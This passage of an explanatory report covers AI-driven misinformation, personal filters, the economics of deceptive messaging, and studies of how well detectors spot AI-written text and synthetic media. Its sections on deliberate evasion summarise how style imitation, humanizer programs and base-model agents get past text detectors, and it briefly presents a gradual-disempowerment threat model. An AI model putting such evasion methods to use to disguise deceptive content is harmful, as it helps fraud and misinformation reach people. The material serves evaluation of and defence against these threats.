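The best evidence on the other side comes from a field experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, gave half of them a quiz about which pictures AI had made and the other half a quiz about where photographs came from. Readers got only 28% of the AI questions right. The AI quiz made them more worried about misinformation and slightly reduced their trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche*.

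Yet they used the paper more. Visits rose by about 2.5% over the next three days. After five months, subscriptions were about one percentage point higher than in the other group, which meant about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every outlet less reliable but harms trustworthy ones less. A trustworthy outlet therefore becomes more valuable relative to the others, even as people trust it less.

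Pollution could therefore bring good newspapers more money, which they could spend on checking. But 94% of the participants already subscribed to a respected paper, and one of the researchers works for it. The result may not extend to people who trust no newspaper or can't afford one.

### Fewer facts in common

Suppose two neighbours' filters each choose 50 of the day's 1,000 news stories. If the filters chose independently, the neighbours would have only 2.5 stories in common on average, whereas two people who read the same 50-story newspaper would have all 50 in common. Real filters would overlap more because they would tend to pick the biggest stories. But even if both neighbours read only accurate reports, they could find it hard to discuss the town's budget because only one of them had heard about the deficit.

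*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI systems fragment people's shared picture of reality when they personalise the content they create as well as the content they recommend. Ferrara similarly expects corrections to miss their audience, because an attacker can send a different story to each small group. Both arguments are about what could happen, and neither measures how much common ground personal filters remove.

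People can also disagree about evidence they all have. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted a recording that he said captured Sudan's army chief discussing an attack on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers later found that AI had generated it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that only 10.3% of comments on the post mentioned AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because its story conflicted with their politics. People who comment on such posts aren't typical of the public, but the case suggests that giving everyone the same filter wouldn't by itself restore agreement.

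### A model of information pollution

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, put many of these spillovers into an economic model. Its participants act in three stages:

1. A platform with no competitors decides how much to moderate and which kinds of content to promote.
2. Producers decide how much high-quality and low-quality content to make, using AI and skilled workers.
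3. Consumers see a rough signal of each item's quality and decide whether to pay the cost of checking it.

The main assumption is that AI can replace skilled workers in making low-quality content, but can only assist them in making high-quality content. If the price of AI halves, the cost of a junk article written almost entirely by AI falls by nearly half, while the cost of an investigation that goes mostly to reporters' wages barely changes. Cheaper AI therefore leads to more low-quality content.

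Zhang and Zhang compare the result with what an imaginary planner would choose for society as a whole, and find three market failures:

- Producers of junk don't pay for the harm it does to readers or to trust in general.
- The platform may earn more by promoting junk and moderating lightly than by doing what is best for its users.
- People who check claims make the quality signal more reliable for everyone, but nobody pays them for it.

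The third failure explains why people do too little checking. If $\pi$ is the accuracy of the quality signal and $V$ is the overall rate of checking, the benefit to society of a little more checking is

$$\text{benefit to the checker} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial V} \times \text{gain to others from a better signal}$$

Suppose a reader would need 20 minutes to check a rumour about the local school. The answer is worth 10 minutes of her time to her and one minute to each of 30 neighbours, so the total benefit is 40 minutes. But she would be 10 minutes worse off, so she doesn't check. A filter that cut her checking time to one minute would solve the problem for this rumour, provided that it passed the answer on to her neighbours.

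In a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, reducing the cost of AI from 1.4 to 0.6 units raised the share of junk in what consumers saw from 57% to 95%. Reducing the cost of checking lowered that share from 77% to 61%, but the model's measure of trust also fell, from 0.31 to 0.24.

This is a model, not a measurement of any real market, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they chose its parameters instead of estimating them from data. The simulation also can't test the main assumption, because they built it in. That assumption could fail if AI became able to do careful reporting cheaply on its own, because the cost of good information might then fall as fast as the cost of junk.

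### When every filter is loyal

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to believe it and pass it on. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas often failed, and the ideas disappeared with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of a culture, an idea could spread even if it harmed the people living with it.

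Kulveit and colleagues expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI intermediaries that curate, interpret and personalise it. A personal filter is one such intermediary. They don't think this shift is obviously bad, but they expect it to leave people less able to steer how their culture develops. They also point out that societies took decades to learn about spam and online radicalisation, and may have less time to learn about subtler AI versions.

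They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough. Suppose every filter in a town correctly learns that its owner finds council meetings boring, and leaves out news about them. Each owner is satisfied, but nobody notices when the council sells a park that most of them valued.

The paper makes an argument about the future and has no data on filters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The council example does not depend on such progress, but owners can easily avoid the problem if they think to ask their filters for important local news.

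### Whether filters would make deception unprofitable

People without filters might still benefit if enough other people used them. Deception would then be less rewarding, and some senders would give up, much as vaccinated people protect others by making it harder for a disease to spread.

Suppose a message costs $c$ to send and earns its sender $g$ on average when it gets through. A share $f$ of people use filters, and each filter catches a share $s$ of deceptive messages. If the sender can't tell who has a filter, his average profit per message is $g(1 - fs) - c$. Sending stops paying when

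$$f \times s > 1 - \frac{c}{g}$$

If a message costs a tenth of a cent to send and earns $1 when it gets through, $c/g$ is 0.001, and filters must stop 99.9% of messages to eliminate the sender's profit. If 80% of people had filters that caught 95% of these messages, the filters would stop 76% overall and cut the sender's average profit from 99.9 cents a message to 23.9 cents. The sender would still earn far more than he spent, and the 20% of people without filters would receive as many deceptive messages as before.

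The result changes a great deal when sending costs more.

| Cost of a message as a share of what it earns | Share of messages that filters must stop | Share of people who need a filter that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | Impossible, even if everyone has one |
| 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 30% | 70% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% |

Filters therefore drive out the least profitable senders first. A fraudster who pays people to talk to each victim might give up at a rate of filter adoption where one who automates the conversation would carry on. AI makes senders harder to drive out by moving them towards the top of the table.

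A deposit lowers them again, because the risk of losing it adds to the cost of each message. In the earlier example, a message that earned $5 required a deposit of more than $250. If filters already stop 76% of messages, the average gain falls to $1.20 and the required deposit to about $60, which more honest strangers could afford. The tax on low-quality content that Zhang and Zhang propose would also raise the sender's costs, but someone would have to decide which content to tax.

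The calculation is too favourable to filters because it assumes that senders can't find out who has one. A sender who can will write only to people without filters, and $f$ then drops out of the calculation. The calculation also covers only senders who want money and need access to an inbox. A government that spreads propaganda may accept a financial loss, and anyone can put a false story on a public website without paying the reader a deposit.

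### Sharing verdicts

Once one filter has identified a fake, it can alert the others at almost no cost. Suppose a criminal sends the same message to 10,000 people, one after another, and only one recipient in 100 has a filter that recognises it. On average, about 100 copies go out before the first report. If every email provider then blocks the message, the other 9,900 never arrive. Sharing the report raises the proportion of copies stopped from about 1% to about 99%, and it protects people who never bought a filter.

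Even 99% isn't enough when $c/g$ is 0.001, but a cost of just over one cent for each dollar earned would now make sending unprofitable. The criminal can respond by sending all the copies at once or by having an AI reword each one. The filters would then have to share something he can't change as easily, such as the bank account that receives the money.

People can pool their judgements too. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members work together to decide whether media are real. The paper offers cautious hope for groups but also considers herding, in which people copy earlier answers and so add little new evidence.

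Somebody still has to pay for the shared list. A company that sells filters may prefer to keep its verdicts for its own customers. Williams fears that AI will similarly help turn shared scientific knowledge into private wealth. A public list would also spread mistakes. When one filter wrongly blocks a plumber's email, he loses one customer, but a shared verdict could cut him off from the whole town. Requiring three independent reports before blocking a message would make this less likely, but about 300 copies of a real fraud, instead of 100, would then go out before the block.

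## How well detectors identify AI-written text

Filters that share verdicts also share mistakes, so the accuracy of detectors matters a great deal. The best text detectors almost never flag human writing as AI-written, and they catch nearly all the text a chatbot writes in answer to a plain request. They miss much more when someone disguises the text, and sometimes when a new model writes it.

### How detectors work

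Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model reads the text one token at a time and estimates how likely each token was, given the ones before it. If it gives the $T$ tokens the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the text's perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every token a one in ten chance, the text has a perplexity of 10. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a low perplexity suggests that an AI wrote the text. Low perplexity is weak evidence on its own, because a standard contract clause is predictable too. Binoculars, a free detector, compares the predictions of two language models. Other detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies within the text.

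To build a trained classifier, a developer collects many human and AI texts and adjusts a neural network until it gives the AI texts higher scores. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, explain that classifiers do very well on text that resembles their training data, but often rely on quirks of particular models or text collections. A developer can reduce false positives by finding human texts that the network wrongly flags as AI and training it on those. The makers of Pangram, the classifier used in the newspaper audit, credit this method for its low false positive rate, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

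Users can't always tell which kind of detector they have bought. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier.

### Text from plain requests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020. The passages came from novels, news articles, blogs, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. Their average length ranged from about 80 words for product reviews to nearly 1,000 for novels. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length. The researchers tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model.

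A score of 0.9 can mean different things on different detectors, so Jabarian and Imas compared detectors under a "policy cap". The user chooses the highest false positive rate she will accept, sets each detector's threshold to stay within it, and measures how much AI text each one misses. The table gives the range across the four AI models.

| Detector | AI text missed with a 0.5% cap | AI text missed with a 1% cap |
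|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false positives without missing a lot of text from at least one model. GPTZero's 100% miss rate overstates its weakness, because the detector gave 0.7% of human passages its highest scores and could stay below the cap only by flagging nothing. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for scoring, which probably makes every detector look slightly more accurate than it is.

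Very short texts were harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, a length that includes many phone messages, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human writing, depending on the genre. It missed 22% of the short news passages written by one model, although that figure seems to come from two misses in nine.

More recent tests support the main result. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from newer models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only written instructions, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text.

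Carbon's result supports the parity argument. Desai and colleagues tested 61 general-purpose models and found that the more capable ones were nearly always better at identifying AI-written text (the correlation was 0.94). On a smaller sample, they asked models to judge both who wrote the words and who supplied the ideas. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got both right 27% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, released in 2026, did so 91% of the time. Using a general-purpose model as a filter may also be cheaper than buying a specialist product. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and would cost $376 at Pangram's standard price. One author works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind. The study tested the models on existing collections of documents, not against senders who knew which detector they had to get past.

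The models did worse when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the text. The best ones recognised the AI's part in the wording about 80% of the time. Some of the misses reflect a disagreement about definitions, since the collection counted a human draft as AI prose even when an AI had changed only 2% of the words. Pangram doesn't label such light edits as AI-assisted, and few readers would want their filters to block text edited so lightly.

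Nobody knows how much AI text these detectors miss in everyday use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false positives among university applications, but couldn't estimate how much AI text was missed because there was no record of which applicants had used AI. Figures for missed text therefore come from experiments where researchers generated the AI text themselves or used collections of text whose authorship was known.

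### Imitating a particular writer

Epoch AI's 2026 test added a simple disguise by having AI models imitate human authors. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, all written before ChatGPT's release and divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each given five real passages by each author and wrote a new one in the same style. Each model then wrote a second passage on the same topic from a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 passages from short prompts.

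| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations of fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of blogs missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

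Pangram had the worst single result, missing 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini (48%). With so few passages, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Scientific papers may be hard to judge because they follow shared conventions, which leave less room for a person's or a chatbot's habits to show.

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labeled a passage "Mixed", meaning partly written by a person and partly by an AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because none of its passages were mixed. A reader who only wants a warning might count it as a success. By that count, Pangram missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero missed 9%.

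A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human writing would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false positives among 495 passages, so that result alone couldn't confirm that Pangram or GPTZero met a 0.5% cap. The passages were also written by established writers, so the results may not apply to someone writing in a second language.

Disguising the AI-written text took only five samples of a person's writing, and a criminal who has taken over a friend's email account will usually find far more.

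### Unfamiliar subjects, languages and models

Detectors can be much less accurate on text unlike what they were trained on. Pudasaini and colleagues built detectors that use measurable features of text, such as sentence length, and evaluated them with the F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most of the AI texts and most of its flags are correct. One detector scored 96.9 out of 100 on new texts from the collection it was trained on, but 67.2 on another collection. Detectors trained on the second, more varied collection scored between 78 and 83 on the first, so a broader range of training text seems to help.

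AI-written social media posts are hard to detect because they are short. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two open models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Existing detectors, none of them commercial, had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.70 on single messages, where guessing would give 0.5. Detectors that the researchers trained on such imitations reached 0.97, but only about 0.72 on messages from real Twitter bots, which were not in the training data.

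The same detectors did much better when they averaged their scores over all of an account's messages. The best one reached 0.99 on the Twitter bots, and about 20 messages per account were enough for 0.97. This agrees with the theoretical argument that evidence accumulates over many messages from one sender. These scores may overstate how well the detectors work on current bots, because the bots in this collection are several years old and had posted messages that revealed they were AI.

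The best detector for each language scored at least 0.93 on the imitations in 16 of the 17 languages, but only 0.73 in Chinese. Desai and colleagues calculated their very low false positive rates for English alone because they suspected that some of the supposedly human texts in other languages were machine translations.

New models cause less predictable problems. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites from each company's older models and tested them on its next one, allowing 1% false positives. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 new models, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released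 in August 2026. A detector can therefore work through several updates and then miss nearly all the text from the next model. GPT-5 and Muse Glimmer were also the new models that differed most in vocabulary from their companies' older ones.

Training on every available model didn't fully solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors together and flagged any abstract that at least one of them flagged. This method caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models flagged only about 1% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse Glimmer's rewrites.

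They also tested Pangram 3.3.2, the version in Epoch AI's test. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 80% of Muse Glimmer's. Four free detectors, including Binoculars, missed more than two thirds of each model's rewrites.

Two differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 97% that Desai and colleagues report for Pangram. Desai and colleagues used a newer version of Pangram, and their figure is for texts whose ideas and words both came from an AI, whereas the rewritten abstracts kept human scientists' ideas. An average over 24 datasets can also hide poor performance in one subject. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two models that were then very new. Pangram labelled at most a quarter of the passages as AI or mixed.

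### Readers who know AI writing well

Some people can recognise AI text without software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, using 300 English articles, half of them written by AI. Five freelancers who often used AI for writing judged every article, and their majority vote was wrong only once, even though some of the articles had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised. Four people who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, judged a set of 60. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance, though they felt confident in their answers.

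The experts looked for words that chatbots often use, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for vague, optimistic endings. People with less experience often suspected any unusual word or neutral tone.

Individual experts were much less reliable than the group. One caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the disguised ones, but the other four outvoted this person. The researchers recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of a freelancer who had done very well, so a typical heavy user of AI may do worse. The models date from 2024, and a similar panel might find text from today's models harder to identify.

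Each expert received $2 per article, so a panel of five cost $10 per article. That might be a reasonable price for settling a dispute about one important document, but checking the reader's 200 daily items would cost $2,000 a day.

### Deliberate evasion and the detector makers' response

Jabarian and Imas (2025) also ran their AI passages through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to make it look human. Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that another humanizer brought Pangram's average score close to zero. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, cut Pangram 4's detection rate from 77% to 24%, at up to 30 times the usual cost per query.

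A price increase of that size would deter some senders more than others. In the earlier example, a message costs a tenth of a cent to send and earns $1 when it gets through, so multiplying the cost by thirty raises it to only three cents. The increase would matter more to someone who sends millions of messages and earns very little from each.

Detector makers respond mainly by retraining. Pangram's maker retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so the results from Epoch AI and from Nakajima and Mizuno describe a version it has since replaced. The detector in *SnapJudge* caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's mathematical proofs at first, and 65% after its developers added a small amount of text from the new models to its training data.

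Retraining against disguised text may also make a detector somewhat less accurate on human writing. Russell and colleagues tested a version of Pangram intended for humanized text. It caught 29 of 30 disguised articles, compared with 27 for the standard version, but wrongly flagged 3 of 30 human articles instead of 2. These differences are too small to settle the question. According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram acknowledges in its technical report that the detector doesn't cover every kind of machine-written text.

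### A test against attackers who adapt

Jabarian and Imas want regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests regulators run on banks. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector whenever a new model appears, and including older models in the tests because people still use them. Both proposals would reveal when a detector had fallen behind new models, but not how it performs against a sender who studies it and changes the text in response.

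A trial that could settle this would need several rounds:

1. Independent organisers collect new human writing, including short messages and work by people writing in a second language, and set a cap on false positives.
2. Attackers with a fixed budget use current AI models to produce text that gets past the detectors and still does its job, such as persuading someone to reply.
3. The detector makers see what got through and retrain their products.
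4. The organisers repeat the trial with new human texts, newer models and attackers who have studied the updated detectors. After every round they publish the error rates and what each successful text cost to produce.

The human writing would be the hardest part to obtain. Researchers usually use text from before ChatGPT because they can be confident that people wrote it, but detector makers may have trained their products on the same text. The organisers might have to pay people to write under supervision. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is no higher than 0.5%, they would need about 600 independent human-written texts with no false positives. For a cap of 0.01%, they would need about 30,000, again with no false positives.

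If detectors became harder to evade with each round of retraining, filters would be gaining on the people who try to fool them. If evasion were still easy after several rounds, readers would have little reason to rely on a text detector against anyone determined to deceive them.

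## How well detectors identify synthetic images, audio and video

Like text detectors, detectors for images, audio and video can miss most of what a new model produces. Websites and phone networks also make detection harder by altering nearly everything people send through them. Several detectors that score almost perfectly on academic test sets do little better than guessing on material from social media.

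### What detectors look for

Some detectors look for traces of the generation process. Many image generators work on a small, compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it, which can leave faint regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. A program can find these patterns, which people can't see, by measuring how much of the picture is coarse shapes and how much is fine texture.

Other detectors look for inconsistencies, such as shadows on a face that don't match the light in the room, or lips that stay open during a "b" or a "p". Some look for physiological signals, such as the slight changes in skin colour that a pulse causes in a video of a face. Looking for a pulse fails when the fake is altered footage of a real person whose pulse is still visible.

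Most current detectors are neural networks trained on examples of real and fake media. Like text classifiers, they can rely on quirks of the collection they were trained on. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) mentions a widely used image collection whose real and fake pictures differed in compression and size, so a detector could score well from those differences alone.

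### What posting and sharing remove

Many websites apply JPEG compression to photographs, which saves space by rounding off fine detail, where many generation traces are found. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, so halving its width removes a pattern that repeats every two pixels. Cropping can remove the only part that someone altered. If someone films a screen, a real camera measures every pixel afresh and adds its own noise.

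*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared political deepfakes from social media with fakes made in laboratories and found clear differences in their fine texture. It attributes these differences partly to compression and editing, and partly to the wider range of AI tools used outside laboratories. The real images in the two sets also differed, because laboratory collections contain many sharp portraits, while social media posts are often small and heavily compressed.

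Miyachi and Uys measured how compression and shrinking affect a detector made by their own company, BitMind. Its AUROC on face-swapped photographs was 0.94 before these changes, 0.86 after JPEG compression and 0.80 after shrinking to 128 pixels. For one face-swapping program and one set of portraits, shrinking reduced it to 0.51, about the same as guessing. An older detector's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.36, so it tended to rate the real photographs as more suspicious than the fakes.

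### From academic test sets to social media

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse detectors perform on material that circulates online. They collected items that people had flagged as possible AI fakes in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The items came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The team decided which were fake by tracing sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out any they couldn't classify.

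They then ran three openly available detectors for each medium, along with 22 commercial models. The averages in the table come from their results for each open detector.

| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the collection | 45 hours | 56.5 hours | 1,975 images |
| Open detectors, average AUROC on academic tests | 0.93 | over 0.99 | 0.97 |
| The same detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
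| Best commercial detector, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Best commercial detector, accuracy | 78% | 89% | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that the open detectors' AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure doesn't match their own results, which imply about 41%, but either way the open detectors performed close to chance. When the best commercial image detector labelled an image fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

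People tended to submit items they couldn't judge for themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than the pictures and clips in an ordinary day's messages. The commercial detectors' audio scores may be too high, because when sources couldn't settle whether a voice was synthetic, the team labeled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Some of the failures came from ordinary editing. Background music made audio detectors about 18% less accurate, and video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake. Old training data also explains much of the fall. After the researchers retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection, the best ones reached 75% accuracy on the remaining videos and 86% on the remaining audio, which made them nearly as accurate as the commercial products.

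### Tests on newer detectors and generators

The April 2026 version of BitMind's detector did only slightly better on the same collection than the best commercial products of December 2024. Its AUROC was 0.92 for images and 0.82 for video. Miyachi and Uys report that when the detector was set to limit false alarms to 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fake ones.

Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools in September 2025 on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated online. The most accurate of the nine image tools, Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time. Four of the others scored below 65%, although several companies advertised accuracy above 98%. The three video tools were right 77%, 75% and 45% of the time. About four fifths of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three tools.

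GPT-5, a general-purpose model, separated real from fake videos better than any of the three specialist tools (an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best of them). Lin and colleagues note that such models can look things up online, so GPT-5 may have found reports about well-known fakes without noticing anything wrong in the footage. A personal filter could do the same with a famous video, but not with a clip made for one victim.

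The most recent test, in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. It started with 271 real five-second clips, each showing one person speaking. An AI model described each clip, and the generators used the descriptions, sometimes with the clip's first frame, to make 2,420 fakes of similar people in similar settings. Nine academic detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier collection of manipulated faces.

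The clips had no sound, and the researchers didn't test commercial products. All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, whereas the new generators create the whole scene. The result is therefore a reason to distrust free detectors that nobody has updated, but it is weaker evidence about the products a reader might buy.

Stuart Thompson's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (New York Times, 2026) describes more than 1,000 tests of detectors and chatbots. The tools recognised real images more reliably than fake ones, and most missed AI edits to real photographs. When the White House posted an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, most of the detectors classified it as real. The tools did better on audio. Seven of them could detect fake audio, according to the reprint in the Oman Observer, and the best two were Sensity and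 Resemble.ai.

### People compared with machines

Shykula and colleagues also showed clips to about 118 volunteers, most of them students at technical universities. The volunteers called 52.6% of the fakes and 24.0% of the real clips "fake". Someone who was only guessing would have called both kinds "fake" equally often, so the volunteers did better than chance, although Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance. Under the bell-curve model, the two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71, roughly level with the best of the nine detectors.

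The volunteers did no better than chance on clips that LTX 2.3 had generated from a real first frame. They called 25% of these clips fake, almost the same share as for real clips, yet three of the detectors had AUROCs of about 0.8 on them. With xAI's Grok Imagine, the volunteers caught 77% of the clips, while eight of the nine detectors did worse than chance. People and detectors apparently relied on different cues, so a filter that combined human judgements with detector scores might do better than either alone.

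People also did poorly in other research. Shykula and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies that found that human accuracy was near chance, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which people identified AI images correctly 62% of the time.

### Deliberate attacks and trusted detectors

None of these fakes was designed to defeat a particular detector. In their review for Microsoft, Young and colleagues speculate that the company's detectors could be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which detectors set to keep false positives low often caught less than 70% of deepfakes, and in some cases less than 30%, when attackers tried to evade them.

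Developers can recover some of the performance that detectors lose under attack by training them on examples of attacks. In Microsoft's experiments, this reduced the success rate of one class of attack from 41% to 2%. Young and colleagues expect the training to stop less sophisticated attackers. They also advise against publishing a detector's confidence scores.

Some argue that better detectors create a danger because people trust them more, so the remaining errors do more damage. Suppose a woman's filter catches 70% of fake voice messages. She knows it is unreliable, so she still rings her daughter before sending money. If a new filter catches 99% and she stops ringing, she will lose money to the one fake in 100 that gets through.

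Detectors can mistake genuine media for AI-generated content, and these errors can spread, though Young and colleagues worry most about missed fakes. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, describes a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. The detector Hive gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background. Social media users then presented the score as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Such errors may become more common, since Young and colleagues expect phones and editing software to add small AI improvements to most pictures. Even Google's watermark detector labelled five apparently genuine photographs as AI-made or AI-edited. Google changed the verdicts to "Unsure" after Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported them.

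### Live calls

A filter on a phone or video call has to classify the call while the caller is still talking, before any fact-check is possible, using only the sound and picture that the connection transmits. A traditional landline carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so any traces of synthesis above that range never reach the filter. Young and colleagues add that fake audio is hard to detect in general because accents, tones of voice and recording quality vary so much.

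Zhang and colleagues report that a model can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and that systems that verify people by their voices make errors up to 23% of the time against high-quality synthetic speech. Companies already sell tools that screen live video calls, but the tests described above used recordings and so don't measure how well those tools work.

False alarms also become more likely when a filter checks a call repeatedly. Suppose it checks a two-minute call every four seconds, with a false positive rate of 1% per check. If the errors were independent, 26% of genuine calls would trigger at least one false alarm over the 30 checks. The filter could wait for several suspicious checks before warning the user, but by then she might have read out her card number. Waiting also wouldn't help much if a bad microphone made every check go wrong.

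The filter may have one advantage, since it can learn from recordings of the person the caller claims to be. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) tests a detector that learns how a particular person's expressions go with their speech. On videos of three public figures made with OpenAI's Sora 2, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.94, while earlier detectors failed to generalise. In a separate test, it also performed well on compressed videos. The reader's filter might learn her daughter's expressions from family videos, but it would have no videos of a bank clerk she has never met.

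### Checks that don't depend on the media

The reader can avoid judging the voice by hanging up and calling her daughter on the number she already has. Raul Liive of Veriff, an identity verification company, recommends this in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026), and also suggests asking how likely the person is to make such a request. Even a perfect voice clone doesn't help the impostor unless he also controls the daughter's phone. Calling one of the senior colleagues back might have exposed the Hong Kong fraud before the employee made the transfers.

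A reader who wants to call the daughter back may feel rude hanging up on someone who sounds frightened, and the daughter may not answer. The reader also has to become suspicious first, unless she makes a rule of calling back whenever someone asks for money. Doppel, a company that sells protection against such scams, told CBS News that only 8% of people in a test realised an AI was calling them. CBS News gives no details of the test, but a fixed rule would also protect people who don't realise this.

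A filter can check a video of a politician by looking for the full recording or for other footage of the same event, which helps because viewers can't ring the politician to ask. NewsGuard confirmed the Netanyahu video by comparing it with other pictures of the café. Chandra and colleagues used a similar method to label items, and disagreed on fewer than 10% of those they labelled twice.

### Testing detectors on unseen generators

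Shykula and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one generator's clips can identify clips from others. They retrained the best of their nine detectors on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo 3.1, although neither was in its training data. On Kling 3.0, it stayed at about 0.70. When they trained the detector on LTX 2.3 instead, its average AUROC across all the generators fell from 0.76 to 0.72. Some traces are therefore common to several generators, but a developer can't easily predict which training clips will teach a detector to find them.

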